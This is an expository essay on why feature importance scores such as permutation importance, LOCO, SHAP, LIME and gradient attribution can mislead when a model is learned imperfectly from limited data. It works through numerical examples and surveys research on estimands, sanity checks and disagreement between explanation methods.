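# Why feature importance scores can mislead when a model is learned imperfectly from limited data

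## From data to model to importance score

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input, or feature, of a predictive model matters, either for a single prediction or overall. A model that forecasts how many bicycles a city will rent out tomorrow might use temperature, season, wind speed and day of the week as features, and importance scores would rank them. Most such scores are post-hoc explanations, meaning that an analyst computes them after training without changing the model. They have become popular because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated to understand directly.

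People use importance scores for two different purposes. An engineer may want to check what a model relies on before a company deploys it. A scientist is often more interested in the world than in the model, and hopes the scores will show which proteins are associated with a disease or which kinds of weather discourage cycling. The scientist's purpose is more demanding because the scores are computed from the model, which is only an approximation of the world fitted to limited data.

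Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give an example using real bicycle rental records for 731 days, with 12 features per day. An analyst uses default settings to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in rentals on days outside the training data. She then computes two standard importance scores and gets two different rankings of the features, and she can't use the model's accuracy to choose between them.

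### How a model comes out of data

The rentals come from a data-generating process, which is the real relationship, including noise, that produced the inputs and the outcomes. Here it is whatever makes people in the city hire a bicycle on a given day, including the weather, their habits and a good deal of chance. The analyst never observes this process, only a finite sample of 731 days from it. She chooses a model family, which is a set of candidate functions (all straight-line formulas, for instance, or all forests of a certain size), and an optimiser, the algorithm that searches the family for a function that fits the sample. The result is the fitted model, a single function that predicts the number of rentals from a day's features. She then computes the importance score from the fitted model. Data from a different two years, another model family or another optimiser could each have given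 her a different function, and so different scores.

To say how good the fitted model is, one needs a loss function $\ell$, which puts a price on each mistake. A common choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The risk of a function $f$ is its expected loss over the whole population of cases:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The best possible predictor, $f^*$, is the function with the lowest risk. Under squared loss, $f^*$ returns the average outcome among all cases that share the same inputs. It still makes errors, since two days with identical weather can have different numbers of riders. The test error is the fitted model's average loss on cases the analyst held back from training, and it estimates that model's risk. The excess risk is the fitted model's risk minus the risk of $f^*$.

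The analyst can measure test error but usually not excess risk, because she does not know how well $f^*$ would do. If her forest leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained, that tenth may be pure chance, or it may contain patterns that a better model would have caught.

In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divided the excess risk into three parts. Let $f^*_F$ be the best function in the chosen family, $f_n$ the function in the family that fits the sample of $n$ cases best, and $\tilde f_n$ the function that the optimiser actually returns. Then, on average over random draws of the sample,

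$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f^*_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error arises because the model family cannot represent $f^*$. If bike rentals rise with temperature but fall in a heatwave, a straight line cannot capture the fall and will overestimate rentals on the hottest days, however many years of records the analyst collects. Estimation error arises because the sample is finite. If the records contain only three snowy days, and a street festival raised rentals on one of them, the best fit may associate snow with more rentals. Optimisation error arises because training does not reach the best fit to the sample, for example because the analyst stops a slow run early.

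Reducing one part of the error can increase another. A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because a flexible function can follow the accidents of a sample more closely. Some optimisation error can be worth accepting. Bottou and Bousquet point out that the sample only stands in for the population, so there is little sense in fitting it to many decimal places. When computing time is the bottleneck, a crude optimiser that gets through more examples can end up with the lower risk. They use optimisation error to mean a shortfall from the best fit, so the term does not cover which of several equally good fits an optimiser reaches. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same split but uses the term more loosely, for the effects of randomness in training, such as the starting values of a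 network's parameters.

### Five kinds of score

**Permutation importance** measures how much worse the fitted model does when one feature turns into noise. The analyst records the model's error, shuffles one column of the data so that each day receives the temperature of some other day, and records the error again. For feature $j$,

$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}), Y)] - \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

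where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features and $\tilde X_j$ has the same distribution as feature $j$ but no connection with anything else. Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any model, and prefer a ratio to a difference: a value of 2 means that the loss doubles under shuffling, and a value of 1 that the model does not rely on the feature at all. They also replace Breiman's single random shuffle with an average over all pairings of different cases, which takes the luck of the shuffle out of the estimate.

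**LOCO**, short for leave-one-covariate-out ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature), involves training a second model. The analyst deletes the feature from the data, runs the whole training procedure again, and takes the rise in error:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = R(f_{-j}) - R(f)$$

LOCO comes from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). It starts from the absolute error, on a new case, of a model refitted without the feature, minus the absolute error of the original model. Estimating LOCO requires learning two functions from data, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes, so imperfect learning can affect the score through either one. Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models does not measure how much either relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance" because the two models have the training algorithm in common. The difference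 matters when a feature has a close substitute. A model may rely heavily on temperature, yet temperature will have a small LOCO score if a model without it can predict nearly as well from the month and the season.

**SHAP** explains a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took it from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when one knows only the features in the set $S$. The score of feature $i$, out of $M$ features in all, is

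$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket contains the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, so the score is the average change over all orderings. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive score has this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

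Most models cannot run with an input missing, so $v(S)$ has to average over values of the absent features, either conditionally or marginally. If the season is known to be summer and temperature is absent, conditional averaging uses only summer temperatures. Marginal averaging uses temperatures from the whole year, so it also evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs such as frost in July. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averaging but often compute it with marginal averaging, treating the features as independent. The two methods agree when the features are independent.

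**LIME**, the work of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also explains one prediction at a time, by fitting a simple model to the complicated one in a small neighbourhood. The procedure generates variants of the input $x$, for a text by deleting random words, and obtains the model's output for each variant. It gives each variant $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that shrinks with distance from $x$, and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

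$$\min_w \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The weights $w$ are the importance scores, and a cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

**Gradient attribution** is the cheapest of the five for a neural network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the observation that in a linear model the size of a weight shows how much its input counts. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the output:

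$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

One backward pass through the network yields all of them. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of the input.

Derivatives have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although the input has moved the output all the way from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input:

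$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output.

### A worked example

Suppose a fitted model is $f = 3a + b$, where the inputs $a$ and $b$ are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Assume at first that learning was perfect, meaning that the outcome is $3a + b$ plus independent noise and the fitted model is $f^*$.

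For permutation importance with squared loss, shuffling replaces $a$ with an unrelated value $\tilde a$, which adds an error of $3(a - \tilde a)$ to the prediction. The variance of $a - \tilde a$ is 2, so the expected loss rises by $9 \times 2 = 18$. The same reasoning for $b$ gives $1 \times 2 = 2$. LOCO gives exactly half these values, 9 and 1, because a model trained without $a$ in effect uses the average of $a$, whereas the shuffled model still uses wrong values of $a$.

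SHAP scores are computed for a particular input, such as $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, where the prediction is 3.5. The expected output is 0 with nothing known, 1.5 with only $a$ known, and 2 with only $b$ known. Feature $a$ adds 1.5 if it comes first and $3.5 - 2 = 1.5$ if it comes second, so its score is 1.5. The same steps give $b$ a score of 2. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ at every input. A local linear fit like LIME's, on $a$ and $b$ themselves, also gives 3 and 1 because the model is linear.

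Now suppose the process generating the data is the same, but learning has gone slightly wrong and the fitted model is $2.5a + 1.2b$. Its excess risk is $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$, which would be hard to notice in a test error if the noise variance were, say, 4.

| Score | $a$ and $b$ when the model is $3a + b$ | $a$ and $b$ when the model is $2.5a + 1.2b$ | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
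| Permutation importance | 18 and 2 | 15 and 2.4 | The model's error, with and without shuffling |
| LOCO (with perfect refits) | 9 and 1 | 8.71 and 0.71 | The errors of two models |
| SHAP at $a = 0.5$, $b = 2$ | 1.5 and 2 | 1.25 and 2.4 | The model's outputs at altered inputs |
| LIME | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 1.2 | The model's outputs near one input |
| Gradient | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 1.2 | The model's slope at one input |

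With the perfect model, four of the scores rank $a$ first and SHAP ranks $b$ first. Neither ranking is a mistake, because SHAP concerns a single case, in which $b$ is far from its average and $a$ is not. Two scores for the same case can also disagree, even when the function is known exactly. One example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule splits it equally between the two inputs, and they consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. So disagreement between scores is not by itself evidence that a model is bad.

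For the faulty model, SHAP, LIME and the gradient correctly describe $2.5a + 1.2b$, but they are calculated without the outcomes, so they cannot show that the true slopes are 3 and 1. Permutation importance uses the outcomes, and its value for $a$ depends on both the true slope and the fitted one. It is twice their product, $2 \times 3 \times 2.5 = 15$. Each LOCO score is too low by 0.29, which is exactly the model's excess risk and more than a quarter of the correct score for the weak feature $b$. Paillard and colleagues prove a general theorem that relates the error in LOCO to the excess risks of the two models it compares.

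### Approximations inside the scores

LIME and SHAP usually add their own error to any gap between the fitted model and $f^*$. LIME draws its variants at random, and a linear formula may describe the model poorly even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful explanation of this form, though one can at least measure how well the formula fits. They regard the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant variants get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Some related methods learn their local explanations from one fixed sample of real data instead of drawing new variants. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) warn that such explanations can overfit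 that sample, much as a model can overfit its training data.

SHAP is difficult to compute exactly because there are so many subsets of features. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets and thirty have over a billion, so for most models software estimates the average from a selection of them. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, estimates it with a weighted linear regression that resembles LIME but uses weights chosen to reproduce the Shapley values. More computing time reduces the sampling error in both LIME and SHAP but doesn't improve the model being explained.

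### What the model uses and what matters in the world

An importance score can be used to answer a model-level question, "what does this fitted model use?", or a world-level question, "what matters in the process that produced the data?" The world-level question is too vague to answer with a number until we specify an estimand, the population quantity that the score is supposed to estimate. For LOCO, the estimand is the risk of the best predictor without feature $j$ minus the risk of the best predictor with all the features.

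Ewald and colleagues distinguish whether a feature carries information about the outcome on its own from whether it adds information when all the other features are known. Neither question is about causes. A feature can be informative in either sense without being informative in the other. If a city had two thermometers on the same roof, the second would be informative on its own but would add almost nothing to the first. If the outcome is whether two fair coins land differently, neither coin alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it.

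A model can rely on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with two identical features, both unrelated to the outcome, and a model that predicts their difference. The difference is always zero, so the features do not make the predictions worse. Shuffling one of them makes the predictions vary, which gives that feature a permutation importance of 2. This score accurately reflects that the model contains both features, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that they are related to the outcome.

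A feature can also affect the outcome and still receive an importance score of zero. For example, one feature might determine the average outcome while another determines only how widely outcomes scatter around that average. Under squared loss, the best possible predictor $f^*$ ignores the second feature, so every score computed from $f^*$ is zero for that feature. Even the best possible predictor therefore captures only the parts of the data-generating process that help reduce the loss.

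An early experiment with LIME shows how the two questions can be confused in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out messages correctly. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was a good answer to the model-level question, and it was useful because it showed that nobody should trust the classifier on other data. "Posting" did predict the label in that collection, but this is not evidence that atheists in general use the word more than Christians do.

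The bicycle analyst's two rankings came from permutation importance and LOCO. Ewald and colleagues explain the conflict by saying that the scores measure different things: permutation importance can be high for a feature that merely shares information with other features, while a non-zero LOCO score indicates that a feature adds information beyond what all the others provide. They conclude that weather conditions, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday all add such information. But the result they rely on assumes that the full model and the model refitted without the feature each predict as well as possible from the features they have. Random forests with default settings, trained on fewer than 731 days of data, are unlikely to do so.

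## The view that scores describe the model and nothing more

Ewald and colleagues went beyond their random forest when they concluded that season, temperature and weekday add information about bicycle rentals. One way to avoid the difficulty is to draw conclusions only about the model. On this view, an importance score is right if it accurately describes the fitted model, however badly that model was learned. When the fitted model was $2.5a + 1.2b$ and the truth was $3a + b$, SHAP gave scores of 1.25 and 2.4 instead of 1.5 and 2. A defender of the view would say that the error is in the model and not in the scores, which describe the model accurately.

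Many uses of importance scores only require them to describe the model. An auditor who asks whether a bank's lending model relies on postcodes wants to know about that model. If the reliance comes from an accident in the training data, she needs a score that reveals it, and a score that reflected the true causes of default would hide it. The same was true for the person who found a classifier separating atheists from Christians by the word "Posting". A refused applicant also needs scores that describe the bank's model, because the outcome depends on that model and not on the best possible predictor.

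### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

The mathematics of SHAP fits this view well. Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a second, simpler model. Let $z'$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present. The explanation model is

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the output with no feature known and the other $\phi_i$ are the importance scores. The three properties that single out the Shapley values serve as axioms for this second model. Lundberg and Lee call them local accuracy (the scores and $\phi_0$ add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency. To state consistency for a given input, write $\Delta_i(f, S)$ for the change in the output of model $f$ when feature $i$ joins the known features $S$. If model $f_2$ replaces model $f_1$, then

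$$\Delta_i(f_2, S) \ge \Delta_i(f_1, S) \ \text{ for every } S \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(f_2) \ge \phi_i(f_1)$$

LIME, with its hand-picked weights, violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

None of the axioms involves the outcome $Y$. Under the consistency axiom, the scores must even follow the model when it is wrong. At $b = 2$, feature $b$ contributes 2 to the output of the correct model, $3a + b$, and 2.4 to the output of the faulty model, $2.5a + 1.2b$, whatever else is known. The score of $b$ therefore cannot fall when the faulty model replaces the correct one. For any linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the fitted weight times the feature's distance from its average, so an error in the weight carries over directly to the score.

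Lundberg and Lee claim more in their introduction than they prove in their theorem. They write that interpreting a model correctly "supports understanding of the process being modeled". It may, but only with a further assumption about how closely the model resembles the process, and their axioms don't include one.

### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values are unique only after someone has defined the model's output when features are absent. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examine the two usual choices, marginal and conditional averaging, which they call interventional and observational.

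A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$, which the model ignores, has correlation $\rho$ with the first. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Under conditional averaging, knowing $x_2$ alone changes the expected output from 0 to $\rho x_2$, while adding $x_2$ to $x_1$ changes nothing. The score of the ignored feature is the average of the two changes:

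$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2$$

When the two features have a correlation of 0.8 and both equal 1, conditional averaging gives a score of 0.4 to the feature the model ignores and 0.6 to the one it uses. Marginal averaging gives them 0 and 1. Both pairs of scores satisfy Lundberg and Lee's axioms. Excluding the first pair requires another axiom, Dummy, which gives a score of zero to any feature that never affects the model's output.

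Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index scored zero under marginal averaging but received some of the credit under conditional averaging. This can help an auditor who wants to know whether a model depends indirectly, through correlated features, on a sensitive feature its designers removed. Chen and colleagues note, though, that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

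They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a bank's applicants, they recommend marginal averaging, which is "true to the model". Using records from a lending site, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This illustrates the point more than it tests it, because the marginal score in a linear model is the change in output from setting a feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better.

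For biological discovery, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" favours scores that are "true to the data". Its experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal averaging did, because it gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. But marginal averaging did about as well when the Lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional averages took six hours.

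Conditional averaging takes account of the correlations among the inputs, but it still explains the fitted model and does not use the outcomes. "True to the data" therefore does not mean "true to the data-generating process", though it is easy to misread that way. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the features are independent, so the two kinds of averaging agree, and both give the scores of the faulty model. Someone who holds that scores describe only the model can therefore accept Chen and colleagues' distinction and still say that both kinds of score describe a model, though one also reflects how the model's inputs vary together.

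### A defence of imperfect methods

The choice of averaging is one of several unsettled questions about importance scores. Christoph Molnar, who has written books on interpretable machine learning, thinks practitioners should use the scores anyway. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* he attacks what he calls explainability perfectionism, the demand that nobody rely on a method until its target has a perfect definition. He once got a shock from a toaster by touching the heating element with a spoon, but he still thinks toasters have a net benefit. Similarly, a paper that constructs a case where SHAP misleads does not show that people should stop using SHAP.

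More technically, he argues that SHAP gives the expected answer where one can check it. Plotting a feature's SHAP scores against its values reproduces the slope of its coefficient in a linear model, and the feature's curve in an additive model, which is a sum of one curve per feature. He adds that in his experience different methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model.

The checks are sound, but they cover models that one could interpret without SHAP, and Molnar says that interpretation becomes trickier when features interact. They also test whether the scores agree with the model, not with the world. He concedes that proving or disproving a net benefit is hardly feasible, since it would take a representative sample of real applications and a measure of success. The toaster analogy is weaker here than it looks because a misleading score, unlike a shock, can go unnoticed. Molnar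 does not defend every use either. In *General pitfalls of model-agnostic interpretation methods for machine learning models*, he, König and colleagues warn against interpreting models that generalise badly and against unjustified causal readings.

### Scrambling the weights

If a score describes a model, it should change when the model changes drastically. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers using saliency maps, which are pictures that show one score per pixel. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the output down to the input, and compared the maps before and after.

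The plain gradient changed when the network was scrambled, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was scrambled. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores lost their connection with the original almost immediately, but its maps still looked similar because the method multiplies by the input, which leaves the image visible.

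In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An analyst judging by eye could have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

The 2018 tests did not include SHAP or LIME, so the results don't apply directly to either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that image methods that leave the gradient calculation unaltered, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do respond to scrambled weights.

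Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a picture of a digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, and their similar maps can both be correct. They designed tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from the map a random network would give. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one.

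Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test can give high scores to useless methods. A method scores well when its two maps have low similarity, and they proved that uncorrelated noise produces very low similarity, so a method that outputs random dots scores very well. Scrambling only the upper layers also leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, and a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after the scrambling. In a different test, which covers highly scored regions with a blurred copy and records how the prediction changes, Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient, which had outperformed it in 2018.

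Both critiques undermine the use of the test to rank methods, but neither disputes that an explanation must depend on the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness, which seems fair.

Feature scores need much more than sensitivity to be useful for debugging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. The explanations they tested were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature scores also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues,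 however, that some explanations may be effective for detecting such reliance. Debugging is the best argument for the model-only view, but even there success is not assured.

### When methods disagree about one model

Molnar's impression that methods usually agree conflicts with the best-known study of the matter. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often met disagreement between explanations of the same prediction. Nearly all of them knew that the numbers from LIME and SHAP are on different scales. What they expected was agreement on which features come out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures, the simplest of which is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

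$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that classified criminal defendants by risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a news classifier, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of only 0.001 across pixels.

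Chance is unlikely to explain this. LIME and SHAP vary between runs, and *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the variation by counting how often repeated runs select the same features. But Krishna and colleagues drew samples until the explanations stabilized, or used far more samples than recommended.

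The usual reply to disagreement between methods is that they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as how to define a feature's absence and which baseline to compare with. They think the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. *XALIGN* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

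Krishna and colleagues' results give the reply some support. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes near the input, while the second multiplies gradients by the input, or by its distance from a baseline, to measure how much a feature has contributed. The gradient and SHAP gave different but correct rankings of $a$ and $b$ for the same reason.

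The reply goes too far if it excuses every conflict. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement, for explanations of the same general type, as a difference due to how the methods mask features or divide the credit for interactions. Under that definition, a method that fails at its own task does not count as disagreeing. Finding such failures requires a known answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) constructs known answers from the behaviour of trained models and compares nine methods with them, on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect.

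On a table with three features, the gradient scored 0.98, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. The gradient had an advantage because the known answer was the change in output when a feature drops by a hundredth of its range, which is almost a derivative. Kernel SHAP measures something different. Such differences in what the methods measure cannot fully explain the results on images. There the known answer was the change in output when one part of a bird's silhouette disappears, which is close to what LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate by blanking out patches. Yet they scored 0.29 and 0.34, and no method exceeded 0.38. LIME separated the bird from the background well but credited the wrong parts of the bird. Some of the shortfall may come from the settings, since Kernel SHAP had only 25 samples per image and the patches need not match the bird's parts.

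The reply also doesn't help people who don't know which question they have asked. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they resolve such conflicts. In 86 percent of the responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanations part of the training objective. This changes the model until the methods agree, which may make the model easier to describe, but the agreement is not evidence that either method was right about the original model.

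Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness*, reject even the modest claim that popular methods describe models reliably. Part of their case is that the methods systematically give importance to features that are independent of the outcome. Defenders of the model-only view have a good answer to this part. If one sensor records a signal plus interference and a second records only the interference, the best possible predictor of the signal subtracts the second reading from the first. The predictor uses the second sensor even though its readings are unrelated to the signal, so a score of zero would misdescribe the predictor. But a scientist who inferred from the non-zero score that the interference is related to the signal would be wrong, even though both the learning and the score were perfect.

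## The view that scores can measure the world under stated conditions

The scientist with the two sensors thought a feature was informative on its own, when it only added information to another feature. Many statisticians believe that importance scores can describe the world if the analyst decides beforehand which kind of association to measure. She should first choose an estimand, a quantity that would have a definite value even if nobody had trained a model. She then estimates it from the data and reports a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples.

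In practice, an analyst often gets a score from a software package first and then wonders what it means. *AICO*, which proposes significance tests for features, describes SHAP, LIME and permutation scores as useful but typically lacking formal statistical guarantees. The statisticians accept that describing a model is worthwhile. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call a feature's importance to a fitted model extrinsic and its importance in the population intrinsic, and think investigators often want to know both.

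### Choosing what to estimate

Suppose a doctor has measured several biomarkers that may indicate a disease. She might ask whether one biomarker is associated with the disease, whether she still needs it when she has all the others, or whether a few specific others could replace it. Ewald and colleagues stress that no score can answer more than one of these questions, and they work out which scores suit each question.

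LOCO suits the question of whether the biomarker improves prediction when all the other features are available. To learn whether the biomarker is associated with the disease at all, the doctor can use LOCI (leave-one-covariate-in), which measures how much the expected loss falls when a model using only the biomarker replaces one that makes a constant prediction. To learn whether a few chosen features could replace the biomarker, she can compare a model trained on those features with one trained on the same features plus the biomarker.

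Conditional feature importance is a variant of permutation importance that redraws the feature only from values that are plausible given the other features, so a January day gets another winter temperature. SAGE applies the Shapley rule to the reduction in risk instead of to a single prediction.

The two thermometers and the two coins show how far these quantities can differ. In the thermometer example, both thermometers always give the same reading, and the outcome is the temperature, which has variance 1, plus noise. In the coin example, the outcome is again whether the coins land differently. The last two columns give the score of one feature under squared loss when every model is the best possible.

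| Score | What a non-zero value shows | Condition for that reading | Thermometer | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The feature is informative on its own | Among cases with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the others | 0, 0.5, 2 or another value | 0.5 |
| LOCI | The feature is informative on its own | The models are the best possible | 1 | 0 |
| LOCO | The feature adds information to all the others | The models are the best possible | 0 | 0.25 |
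| Conditional feature importance | The feature adds information to all the others | The redrawn values have the right distribution | 0 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, with conditional averaging | The feature adds information to some set of the others, possibly an empty one | The model is the best possible | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Permutation importance has no single value for the thermometer. Models that use only this thermometer, only the other one, or the average of the two make identical predictions on every real day, so all three are equally good versions of $f^*$, and no amount of real data could distinguish them. Shuffling creates days on which the thermometers disagree and the models' predictions differ, so the scores are 2, 0 and 0.5 respectively. Paillard and colleagues accordingly list permutation importance among the methods that lack a population-level estimand, although they also analyse it under the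 assumption that every combination of feature values can occur.

The coins violate the condition in the table because, once the outcome is known, each coin determines the other. A permutation importance of 0.5 therefore does not show that either coin is informative on its own.

Ewald and colleagues found the same problem in a model they trained. They simulated 10,000 cases with five features, the first two of which were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7 percent of the variation on test data but included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. This term is close to zero in the data because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal. When $x_1$ is shuffled, however, the term alone adds about $2 \times 0.36^2 = 0.26$ to the squared error, compared with a total test error of 0.01. Both features therefore appeared relevant under permutation importance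 but not under LOCI.

Conditional feature importance is unusual because a non-zero value is meaningful even when the model is poor. If a feature adds no information to the others, redrawing its values correctly produces cases that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, so even a terrible model does equally well on both. However, redrawing the values correctly requires knowing how the feature depends on all the others, and the analyst usually has to estimate that too.

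Scores of zero are harder to interpret, since under squared loss $f^*$ does not depend on a feature that affects only the spread of the outcomes. Cross-entropy, a loss for probability forecasts, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. The best predictor under this loss is the whole distribution of outcomes, not just its average. Ewald and colleagues show that with this predictor, a LOCO score of zero does imply that the feature adds no information.

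### What a valid interval requires

Brian Williamson and three colleagues published the best-known framework for attaching intervals to such estimands in 2023. For a single feature they use the LOCO estimand, which in symbols is

$$\psi_j = R(f^*_{-j}) - R(f^*)$$

Here $f^*_{-j}$ is the best possible predictor without feature $j$. The difference cannot be negative, because a predictor with access to feature $j$ does not have to use it.

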